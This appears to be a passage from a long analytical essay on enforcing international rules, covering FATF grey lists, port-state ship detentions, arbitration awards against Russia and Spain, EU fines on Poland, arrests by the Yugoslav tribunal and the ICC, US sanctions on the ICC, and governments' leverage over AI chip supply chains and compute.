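The Group of Seven large industrial democracies created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. FATF sends experts to assess each country's laws and how well they work, and it publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses. It is not based on a treaty and cannot issue rulings. Its "grey list" is for countries that have promised to correct their weaknesses within an agreed time (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). Its blacklist is for the worst cases, and FATF may ask governments to take countermeasures against those countries.

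The grey list does not forbid any transaction. But international payments usually pass through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for banks in other countries and risk heavy fines if they handle dirty money. Many banks therefore build the list into their automated risk systems. When a country is listed, they ask more questions, lower their limits, or drop clients there because checking them is no longer worth the expense.

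Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, measured the effect of grey-listing across 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed. Countries get listed because their controls are weak, which may scare off investors even without a listing. To separate the two effects, Lagarda and Verastegui first compared each country's flows around the time of listing with what economic conditions would predict, using machine learning to choose the control variables. They then looked for a sudden break at the date of publication, since the country's underlying weaknesses would hardly have changed overnight.

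The first method showed a fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for a country that produces $10 billion a quarter. The second method showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication. Changes in outflows were smaller and less consistent. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, perhaps because banks find it expensive to rebuild ended relationships.

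An earlier paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), gave a much higher estimate. Using data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, it estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Some older studies reviewed in the paper found little or no effect. It now seems fairly clear that gray-listing reduces inflows, but not by how much. Some of the missing money may have moved through informal channels, although the paper's check suggests that this explains only a small part of the fall.

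None of these figures is evidence that listing reduces money laundering, as Lagarda and Verastegui point out. They also cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A government can pass the laws FATF wants without prosecuting anyone. Because much of the lost business does not return after delisting, the fear of being listed may motivate governments more than the prospect of removal.

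On 30 October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list, after visits to check that they had completed their action plans, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remain on the blacklist. FATF has warned Myanmar that it may call for countermeasures if it sees no further progress by February 2027, but the warning concerns fraud and money laundering, not the genocide judgment.

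The FATF lists get much of their force from large financial centres, above all the United States, whose banks clear most dollar payments. The National Law Review stresses that American banks' legal duties come from American law, and that FATF does not require extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country. Banks that drop such customers altogether do so without having been ordered to.

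Large states can also protect a country from being blacklisted. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine then campaigned to have Russia blacklisted. In October 2024 China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected the proposal, according to a Reuters report cited by O'Donoghue of the trade publication AML Intelligence. FATF works by consensus, so a few governments can block a listing. Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a London research institute, told the Kyiv Independent (*Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia*) that blacklisting would have forced banks in countries indifferent to the war to look at their Russian transactions.

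### Ships in port

A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, and some registries attract business with lax checks. International rules on safety and pollution would have little effect if only the country of registration, the flag state, enforced them, so port states also inspect foreign ships. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, each tanker above a certain size must carry a certificate showing that it has the required equipment. Port officials can check the certificate and the ship, and detain a dangerously substandard vessel until the owner repairs it. They hold ships from countries outside the treaty to the same construction standards, so owners gain no advantage by registering there.

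The owner of a detained ship earns nothing while it sits in port. Inspectors have physical control of the ship and do not need the flag state's agreement to detain it. Hathaway and Shapiro call this a mixed system because a captain might ignore an order to stay, and the port state would then have to stop the ship by force.

Even a small country can detain a ship in its harbour, but the owner can avoid that harbour. Avoiding all of Europe would be hard, and European governments began to coordinate their inspections in 1982. Other regions copied them. The governments in each group share their records, inspect ships from badly performing flags more often, and can ban a repeatedly detained ship from all their ports.

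International rules often follow those of the largest markets. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, the United States passed a law on its own requiring tankers visiting its ports to have double hulls. The UN's shipping agency adopted a similar requirement for new tankers two years after the American law.

The system is weakest against ships that can trade profitably elsewhere. Since 2022 hundreds of ageing tankers, many with doubtful insurance or false flags, have carried Russian oil to buyers such as India and China without calling at Western ports. In September 2025 the French navy boarded one of them, the *Boracay*, off France's Atlantic coast because it doubted the ship's nationality, but the tanker sailed on within days.

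### How an award becomes a claim on property

A company that wins an arbitration against a state can ask a foreign court to collect its money, which the winner of an ICJ case usually cannot do. Born (2012), in *A New Generation of International Adjudication*, argues that scholars who call international decisions unenforceable have overlooked these arbitration awards, which creditors can often enforce against a state's commercial property.

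An investment treaty lets a foreign investor bring a claim against the government before arbitrators. If the investor wins and the government refuses to pay, collection takes four steps:

1. The investor takes the award to a court in any country where the state may have property.
2. The court decides whether to recognise the award. Under the New York Convention of 1958 it can refuse only on a few grounds, such as the lack of a valid agreement to arbitrate. Awards from the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, leave national judges even less room.
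3. The court enters a judgment for the sum, which the investor can use like any other judgment.
4. The investor finds property and asks the court to seize and sell it.

State immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country, can block the claim at two steps. At the second, the state may argue that the court has no power over it, though judges often reject this if the state agreed to arbitrate. At the fourth, immunity protects embassies, warships and usually central bank reserves. The investor therefore needs property that the state uses for business, but governments keep much of that in legally separate companies.

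### Yukos against Russia

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company until the government dismantled it through tax claims and forced sales. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague found that Russia had expropriated the company and awarded its former majority shareholders $50 billion, as The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) reports. With interest, the debt had passed $66 billion by March 2026, according to *Yukos arbitration award against Russia* (2026), a notice from 4 Stone Buildings, the chambers of two of the shareholders' barristers.

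Russia spent eleven years trying to have Dutch courts annul the awards. One court did so in 2016, but a higher court reversed it, and the Dutch Supreme Court ended the matter in October 2025. *The Yukos Saga Continues* (Rogers, Beale and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's Court of Appeal held in February 2025 that Russia could not claim immunity. On 2 March 2026 an English judge dismissed Russia's remaining objections, except to about $50 million in legal costs. Russia had accused the company's former owners of fraud, but the judge said that the enforcement rules can be relied on "by sinners, no less than by saints", according to BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026).

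American judges have been more cautious. In August 2025, an appeals court in Washington sent the case back to a lower court, which must decide for itself whether Russia ever agreed to arbitrate (Bloomberg Law, *Yukos Investors Set Back in Wresting $50 Billion From Russia*, 2025). The executive branch can also influence such cases. In July 2026, in a separate Yukos claim for about $5 billion, the Trump administration urged the same appeals court to examine closely a Russian court's finding that the arbitration agreement was invalid (Simson, *DOJ Hints Russian Court Ruling May Not Stop $5B Award*, 2026).

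The shareholders have recovered very little. They reported their first success in June 2024, when they auctioned eighteen Russian-owned liquor trademarks in the Netherlands, including Stolichnaya vodka, according to The Jerusalem Post. Vodka brands in one small market can cover only a small fraction of the $66 billion debt. The $300 billion in frozen Russian central bank money would pay it more than four times over, but immunity generally prevents private creditors from seizing that money.

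Russia has also pressured the countries where creditors looked for its property. When Belgium and France froze Russian accounts in 2015 at the shareholders' request, Russia threatened to do the same to Belgian and French property on its territory. Belgium soon released the accounts of Russia's diplomatic missions, and both countries then passed laws making it harder to seize a foreign state's assets, although other creditors and other governments had also given them reasons to do so. Still, a smaller debtor would have had less to threaten them with.

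### Solar investors against Spain

Spain attracted investors to wind and solar power with generous subsidies, then cut them in 2013. Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review Spain* (2026) reports that investors have brought 52 arbitrations and won 27, some of which Spain is still challenging. It puts the unpaid total at roughly $1.5 billion across 15 to 24 awards. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the total at more than €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs.

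The EU forbids Spain to pay these awards, although Spain can afford to and generally obeys courts. The EU's highest court does not allow investors from one member state to take another member state to arbitration under the energy treaty they used. The European Commission also regards payment as an illegal subsidy. In 2025 it ordered Spain not to pay one investor, Antin, and to prevent anyone from enforcing that award, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). A Swedish court has declared another award invalid for similar reasons. Spain therefore has to break either EU law or its obligation to the investors, and the EU can do it more harm than the investors can.

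This has not swayed most courts outside the EU. Australia's Federal Court found that Spain had waived its immunity in cases over awards worth about €500 million, according to the energy law journal OGEL. In November 2025, a court in Washington entered a $47.6 million judgment against Spain. The creditor, Blasket, a fund that buys such awards from investors, then asked permission to start enforcing the judgment and subpoenaed information about Spanish assets, while Spain asked for a delay (Transnational Dispute Management's *Blasket Renewable Investments LLC v Kingdom of Spain* (2026)). By July 2026, an American court had entered another judgment against Spain, for $28.1 million, according to Mealey's' *Judge Awards $28.1M Against Spain In ICSID Energy Award Case* (2026).

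Blasket has been less successful in London, where the Commercial Court ruled in November 2025 that investors cannot sell these awards to funds like it (The Olive Press, 2025). The ruling matters because many original investors would rather sell a claim at a discount than spend years pursuing a government around the world.

Spain paid a judgment on one of the awards for the first time in 2025. It paid Blasket €32 million after a long search for Spanish assets abroad, according to Blasket's lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2025). That is about 1.4 percent of the sum still unpaid in May 2026. Creditors are now pursuing the fees that airlines pay Spain for air navigation.

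These two debtors have both paid little, though they differ in almost every other way. Courts in Britain, the United States and Australia can make refusing to pay expensive and embarrassing, but a government that wants to resist can protect its property for many years by keeping it at home or claiming immunity.

### Fines that Poland could not withhold

The EU could collect a fine from Poland without searching for Polish property, because it already held money that it owed to Poland. In May 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border, until the Court ruled on a Czech complaint about damage to groundwater. Poland kept mining, so in September the Court fined it €500,000 a day. When Poland refused to pay, the European Commission deducted the total, about €68 million, from EU funds due to Poland.

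In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay a second, larger fine of €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. The Court halved the rate in April 2023, after Poland had abolished the chamber and made other changes that met part of the order. The fine ended with the final judgment that June, having cost Poland more than €500 million. The Commission also collected this fine by deduction, and EU judges have rejected Polish challenges to the method.

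The Commission was certain to collect the fines in both cases, but Poland still did not comply promptly. The Turów mine never closed, and the Czech government withdrew its case after Poland settled in February 2022 for €45 million. In the case about judges, the Commission put more pressure on Poland by withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money, an amount that a fine of €1 million a day would take almost a century to reach. The Commission required Poland to change its disciplinary rules for judges, among other reforms, and released the money only after a new government took office in December 2023.

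The EU could enforce the ruling against Poland without a great power's help because Poland received more from the EU budget than it paid in, and had accepted the EU's courts and deductions as part of membership. Few international bodies hold that much of their members' money.

### When a rule reaches companies

Rules that apply to companies, such as American controls on chip exports, can work even where a company's own government objects. A bank gains nothing by defying an American regulator and may lose its access to dollars, whereas a government may win votes by defying a foreign court. Companies also cannot claim state immunity, and their ships, accounts and customers are often spread over many countries.

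When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to obey them. The French oil company Total pulled out of a large Iranian gas project anyway. It had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, so obeying the EU would have put the whole company at risk.

But Total was not obeying an international ruling. The Security Council had endorsed the nuclear agreement that the United States abandoned. Companies respond to the government that controls the market they need, whether that government is enforcing international law, ignoring it or working against it. A port inspector who applies an agreed standard has less freedom to depart from international law, because other states can check the ship against the same text.

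Companies also react more crudely than governments intend. A bank that closes every account in a grey-listed country hurts importers and families who receive money from relatives abroad, although they had no part in the weak laws that put the country on the list. Excluded companies can adapt by changing a ship's flag or trading through a new firm with no record.

Some targets have too little business abroad for exclusion to hurt them. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from its financial system for dealing with Iranian banks. Kunlun had few dealings in dollars and belonged to a Chinese state oil company, and it kept handling payments for Iranian oil for years.

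## Arrest warrants with and without great-power support

International criminal courts try people rather than states. The two best-known ones have no police of their own and cannot hold a trial until someone delivers the accused. An arrest warrant therefore works like a ruling addressed to governments, which have to find the suspect and hand him over.

The Security Council unanimously created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in May 1993, during the wars that followed the country's break-up, and every UN member had a duty to cooperate with it. The International Criminal Court (ICC) opened in 2002 under a treaty, the Rome Statute, which now has 125 members. The United States, Russia and China have not joined. The ICC can still charge their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory, but in general only members have to carry out its arrest warrants.

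### How the Yugoslav tribunal got its suspects

The tribunal indicted 161 people, and none is still at large.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Convicted | 93 |
| Acquitted | 18 |
| Sent to a national court | 13 |
| Died before the case ended | 17 |
| Indictment withdrawn | 20 |

Northeastern University School of Law gives 89 convictions, but a few cases were still open at the time. The final figure is 93, based on the 111 completed trials and 18 lasting acquittals listed in the encyclopedia entry *International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia*. Ten of the seventeen accused who died never reached The Hague. Excluding those ten and the people whose indictments were withdrawn, the tribunal dealt in person with 131 of the 161 people it indicted, or 81 percent.

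By June 1996 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held only seven of the accused. NATO had caught none of them, although some 60,000 NATO-led troops had been keeping the peace in Bosnia for six months. The troops had orders to detain suspects they met in the course of other duties, but commanders did not go looking for them because they feared casualties and reprisals.

That changed on 10 July 1997, when British special forces went to arrest two Bosnian Serbs in the Prijedor area. They seized one and shot the other dead after he opened fire. Dutch and American troops made arrests over the following months, and some suspects gave themselves up rather than wait for a raid. By mid-1998 the tribunal held about two dozen people. Its legal powers were the same as in 1996, so the troops' new willingness to act probably explains much of the difference. The prosecutor had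 also begun to keep some indictments secret, which made suspects easier to surprise, but the tribunal still needed troops to arrest them.

NATO's peacekeepers in Bosnia could not make arrests in Serbia or Croatia, so outside governments used financial pressure there. In October 1997 ten Bosnian Croats surrendered together after the United States held up international loans to Croatia. The US Congress later made aid to Serbia depend on cooperation with the tribunal, with a deadline of 31 March 2001. Serbian police arrested Slobodan Milošević, the former president, on 1 April. The Serbian government flew him to The Hague on 28 June, the day before a donors' conference that pledged about $1.3 billion.

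The European Union (EU) could offer more, since both Croatia and Serbia wanted to join it. In March 2005 it postponed membership talks with Croatia because General Ante Gotovina was still free. The talks opened that October, after the tribunal's prosecutor reported that Croatia was cooperating fully. Spanish police caught Gotovina in the Canary Islands in December. The tribunal convicted him in 2011, but its appeal judges acquitted him the next year. More than a dozen suspects went from Serbia to The Hague in the months before an EU decision on closer ties in April 2005. In 2006 the EU suspended negotiations with Serbia because it had not handed over Ratko Mladić, the wartime Bosnian Serb commander.

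The ICTY's timeline, *20 Years of International Justice*, shows that Mladić evaded arrest for sixteen years and Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb political leader, for thirteen. Serbia arrested Karadžić in July 2008, two weeks after a more pro-European government took office. It caught Mladić in May 2011 and the last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, that July. HuffPost UK reported that the EU's leaders promptly called Hadžić's arrest a further step towards Serbia's "European perspective". Serbia became an official candidate for membership in March 2012.

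In the earlier inequality, the EU had increased B, the value of the cooperation that Serbia would lose by defying the tribunal. But the offer of membership had existed for years before Karadžić's arrest, so the change of government better explains the timing. Surrendering suspects could also be dangerous for politicians. In 2003, assassins linked to opponents of the tribunal killed Zoran Đinđić, the prime minister who had sent Milošević to The Hague.

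### The ICC's arrests, and why the comparison is rough

*ICC and its arrest warrants* (Sharma, 2024) counts 59 warrants by November 2024, which had led to 21 arrests (36 percent). Another 30 suspects were still at large, and most of the others had died. The University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* puts the total at over 60 warrants by early 2026, with 32 suspects at large, 13 convictions (some only for witness tampering) and 4 acquittals. The Court had also summoned nine people to appear without arresting them.

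The two courts differ in more than great-power backing, so the 45-point gap between them does not measure the effect of that backing. The Yugoslav tribunal dealt with one region at a time when the United States had no serious rival. Many foreign troops were stationed in part of that region, and most of its countries hoped to join the EU. The ICC's cases are spread over several continents, and some of its warrants are only a year or two old. Its most prominent suspects also include leaders still in office. The Yugoslav tribunal had few such suspects, and when it indicted Milošević in May 1999, while he was president, nobody arrested him until he had lost power.

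The tribunal also never charged a soldier or official of a permanent member with war crimes. In 2000 its prosecutor declined to open an investigation into NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Nobody knows whether the United States and Britain would have kept supporting the tribunal if she had charged their pilots.

The United States has not joined the ICC, but it helped the Court gain custody of two suspects. In March 2013 Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, walked into the American embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague, and American diplomats arranged his transfer. In January 2015 American soldiers in the Central African Republic took custody of Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, and passed him on. The Court convicted both men. Ntaganda had chosen to surrender and Ongwen had left his commander, so American help made the transfers easier but may not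 have been the reason they stopped evading arrest.

### Four leaders and the states that could arrest them

| Suspect | Warrant | States that had him within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar al-Bashir, Sudan | 2009 and 2010 | South Africa, Jordan and others, later Sudan | Not surrendered |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | 2023 | Mongolia, Tajikistan | Not arrested |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | 2024 | Hungary | Not arrested |
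| Rodrigo Duterte, Philippines | 2025 | Philippines | Surrendered in five days |

The Security Council referred the killings in Sudan's Darfur region to the ICC in 2005, with the United States and China abstaining. Sudan was not a member of the court, but the resolution obliged it to cooperate. When Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, travelled abroad despite ICC warrants for his arrest, the Council took no action against the states that received him. The African Union had told its members not to arrest him, and several governments argued that a serving head of state was immune.

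South Africa let Omar al-Bashir attend a summit in June 2015. A court in Pretoria ordered the government to keep him in the country while it heard the case, but he flew out from a military airfield. Koh's domestic route to compliance failed here, even though South Africa had independent judges and a law implementing the Rome Statute, because the government controlled the airfield. Jordan also let al-Bashir come and go in 2017, and the ICC later rejected its argument that he was immune from arrest.

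Malawi welcomed al-Bashir in 2011, but in 2012 a new president, Joyce Banda, gave up hosting an African Union summit rather than admit him. She was trying to win back Western aid and worried about the economic consequences of admitting him. Donors could thus keep al-Bashir out of a poor country, but this did not bring him closer to a trial.

Sudan's generals overthrew Omar al-Bashir in 2019 and imprisoned him. Civilian ministers agreed two years later to send him to The Hague, but the army never did. Some of its leaders had served in Darfur and had reason to fear what he might say in court. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the ICC's early warrants for al-Bashir and the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi were never executed.

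Putin's warrant, issued in March 2023, concerns the deportation of Ukrainian children. South Africa faced the same problem as in 2015 when it was due to host him that August. President Ramaphosa warned that arresting Putin would amount to a declaration of war, and Putin took part by video. Mongolia, an ICC member that buys nearly all its fuel from Russia, received him with a guard of honour in September 2024. ICC judges found Mongolia in breach, but it suffered no penalty. Tajikistan, which hosts a Russian military base, has twice failed to arrest him, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), and gave notice on 20 November 2026 that it was leaving the Court.

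For Mongolia and Tajikistan, the prospect of a great power's hostility increased C, the harm from complying. Mongolia might have lost its fuel supply if it had arrested Putin, while ignoring the warrant led only to a finding by judges that it had failed to comply. The warrant still restricted where Putin could go.

The ICC issued its warrant for Netanyahu, for alleged crimes in Gaza, in November 2024. Hungary hosted him the following April, and during the visit Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced that the country would leave the ICC. Orbán's own sympathies were enough to lead him to this decision without an American threat. After he lost the April 2026 election, his successor, Péter Magyar, stopped the withdrawal before it took effect on 2 June, as The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC* reported. Magyar had promised to carry out the Court's warrants,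 although he also invited Netanyahu to an anniversary in Budapest. Other European governments have hedged. France suggested in 2024 that leaders of non-member states might keep their immunity.

Duterte's case went differently. As president, he took the Philippines out of the ICC after its prosecutor began looking into his war on drugs, in which police and gunmen killed thousands of people. The withdrawal took effect in March 2019. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., won in 2022 with Duterte's daughter Sara as his running mate, and as late as January 2024 he promised not to help the investigation.

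Then the two families fell out. In November 2024 Sara Duterte, the vice president, said she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if she were killed, and the House of Representatives impeached her the following February. The ICC issued its warrant for her father on 7 March 2025, and Philippine police arrested him at Manila airport four days later. A plane took him to The Hague the same night (MindaNews, *Duterte’s trial at the ICC starts on November 30, 2026*, 2026).

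No great power is known to have pressed Marcos to make the arrest. The United States, his main ally, had authorised sanctions on ICC officials a month earlier but did not intervene. The domestic quarrel best explains the arrest, because the ICC had been investigating for years and the Philippines had less legal obligation to help than when it was a member. A change of leadership does not always lead to a handover, as al-Bashir's case shows. Marcos could remove a rival without exposing himself to prosecution, but Sudan's generals could not be sure they would escape it if they handed over al-Bashir.

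Duterte's lawyer argued that the Court had lost jurisdiction when the Philippines left, and that the police had bypassed due process. The Court maintains that it can still try crimes from before the withdrawal, according to NZ Herald's *Duterte charged with crimes against humanity at international court*. Judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity in April 2026, and the trial opened on 30 November. Ronald dela Rosa, Duterte's former police chief, went into hiding after a standoff at the Senate in which shots were fired. Associated Press' *ICC trial for ex-Philippine President Duterte to start in November* (2026) reported that the authorities have vowed to hand him over too.

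### American sanctions on the Court

When a great power stands aside, the ICC must find other governments willing to carry out its warrants. A great power that opposes the Court can also penalise it and everyone who works with it. A Moscow court sentenced the ICC's prosecutor and several judges to prison in absentia in December 2025, but few of them needed to visit Russia, so the sentences did limited damage. The United States can do far more damage because the Court's banks and suppliers need access to American markets.

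American policy has depended heavily on who the suspects are. The first Trump administration sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor in 2020 over an investigation that included American personnel in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted those sanctions and later ordered officials to share evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine with the Court. In February 2025 Trump authorised new sanctions by executive order. The order, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (White House, 2025), argued that the Court's actions exposed American personnel to "harassment, abuse, and possible arrest" and threatened allies such as Israel.

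By August 2026 the US sanctions list included nine of the ICC's eighteen judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and a senior trial lawyer, according to Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). The Court's member states had removed the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in July for serious misconduct unrelated to the sanctions. The sanctions freeze a listed person's property in the United States, bar that person and close family from entering the country, and forbid Americans to provide services to anyone listed. Judge Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

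Foreign companies also avoid dealing with sanctioned people, because a bank in Amsterdam or Paris could lose its access to dollars if it handled their money. The same leverage makes the money-laundering lists effective, but here it is used against a court.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC as an institution. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The Treasury issued licences that allow some dealings to continue. According to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026), one of them covers members' contributions, salaries, rent and insurance until 7 April 2027, so the sanctions have not yet had their full effect.

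Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the Court has prepared for that date by replacing Microsoft products with open-source software, ending a contract with a French insurer and paying staff part of their salaries in advance. Japan, the Court's largest contributor, paid its annual share early. Banking services are harder to replace, and diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the Court's funds. The sanctions have already delayed medical care for victims by more than a year because a partner organisation pulled out of the project.

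Human Rights Watch wants the EU to apply its blocking statute, which failed to keep Total in Iran when American sanctions returned in 2018. It would probably help more if a central bank agreed to hold the Court's money, since central banks depend far less on American customers. Opponents of the sanctions have also brought seven lawsuits in American federal courts.

The United States has also urged members of the International Criminal Court to leave. Seven decided to do so in the year to November 2026: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan. Human Rights Watch cautions that not all of these decisions can be linked to American pressure. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali have military governments close to Russia, and Tajikistan had its own difficulties over the warrant for Putin. Withdrawal takes a year and does not cancel duties that arose during membership.

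The sanctions had not stopped the Court's work by the end of November. Duterte's trial began as planned, on the day the member states opened their annual meeting, which they held in The Hague instead of New York so that sanctioned officials could attend. The members were divided over what to offer Washington, which wants the ICC to try only citizens of member states. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports that diplomats thought blanket immunity for non-members unlikely but saw room to clarify the position of sitting heads of state, and that one mentioned exempting soldiers on international missions. An exemption for sitting leaders would protect Putin as well as Netanyahu.

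The members could not amend the Rome Statute before the American licence expires in April, even if they gave in completely. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of them, and the earliest possible vote is in December 2027, according to Infokava, which cites the news site JusticeInfo. Seven-eighths of the members would then probably have to ratify any change to the Court's jurisdiction over non-members.

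## Which governments could enforce rules on AI developers and compute

The United States can hurt the International Criminal Court because few banks or suppliers can do without American customers. AI developers are similarly vulnerable because they need huge numbers of advanced chips, and a small group of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan controls the hardest steps in making them. The governments of those places could enforce an international rule on AI, or refuse to.

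### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A chip factory uses a lithography machine to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML buys the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes the light source in California, so the US government has some legal authority over the machines too. Factories also need tools to etch, coat and inspect the wafers, and these tools come mostly from American companies and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

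Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced processors with this equipment. Its main factories are in Taiwan, though it also produces chips in Arizona. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it.

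Nvidia, in California, designs the processors that most developers use but owns no chip factories. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Cloud companies and AI developers install the finished chips by the thousand in data centres.

| Stage | Main companies | Governments with legal power over them |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
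| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
| Data centres | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Alibaba | The country where the building stands |

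Control over an early stage of chip production works slowly. A government that refuses to export a lithography machine limits what a factory can make years from now, but doesn't affect chips already in use. A government with a data centre on its own territory can shut it down the same day by cutting off the electricity.

### Where the compute is

In July 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI published an estimate that the United States accounts for about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

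Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published the same percentages in April 2025 for a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. The panel may have taken its figures from that dataset, which would make them more than a year old. Epoch built the dataset from public reports and estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Chinese owners publish less about their machines than they used to, so China's true share could be higher.

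Researchers at Oxford University used a different method in 2025, mapping where cloud companies rent out AI chips. They found such data centres in only 32 countries, and American and Chinese companies ran more than nine-tenths of them. This measures access rather than processing power, but it also points to two dominant countries. A developer in a third country may be using a data centre that its own government could close and an American company could disconnect remotely.

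### What each government can do alone

| Government | Exports it can license | Data centres it can inspect or close | Developers it can fine or bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips, design software, factory tools | About three-quarters of known AI compute | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| China | Rare earths, gallium, germanium | About 15 percent | DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies |
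| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Few | None at the frontier |
| Taiwan | Finished processors | Few | None at the frontier |
| South Korea and Japan | Memory, factory tools, chemicals | Few | A few national developers |
| European Union (EU) | None, since member states issue the licences | Few, through its members | Any company that offers its models in the EU |

American export law reaches furthest, because the Commerce Department can require a licence even for a chip made abroad if the factory used American technology, which every advanced factory does. The federal government has chosen to do much less at home. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers of the most capable models to give the government up to thirty days' access before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing system. California can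 fine a frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of a state safety law, a trivial sum for these companies.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, so it already has something like a licensing system. It can also stop foreigners from buying Chinese technology. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool that Chinese founders developed.

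The smaller suppliers have powers that would be risky to use. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars. China stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, European car factories ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and both South Korean memory companies have large factories in China. Any of these governments would probably want a great power's backing before cutting off a major customer.

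China has shown that it can also retaliate against the United States. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and chip-making equipment. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for foreign products containing even traces of them. Within weeks China had suspended the scheme for a year, and the United States had suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. The trade truce between the two countries now runs until January 2027.

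### How the American chip controls have worked

The United States first restricted the sale of AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that fell under the limits, and Washington lowered the limits a year later. Nvidia then produced an even weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 but let them resume that summer in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December the president agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

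Smugglers supplied some of what Nvidia could not sell legally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is patchy. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips, or less than 4 percent of the median estimate for a single year. If the estimate is even roughly right, most smugglers are not caught, so p in the earlier inequality is low.

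Huawei also got TSMC processors through another company. TSMC stopped supplying that company in 2024, after analysts found a TSMC chip in a Huawei product.

Chinese companies have also been able to use American chips legally by renting them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

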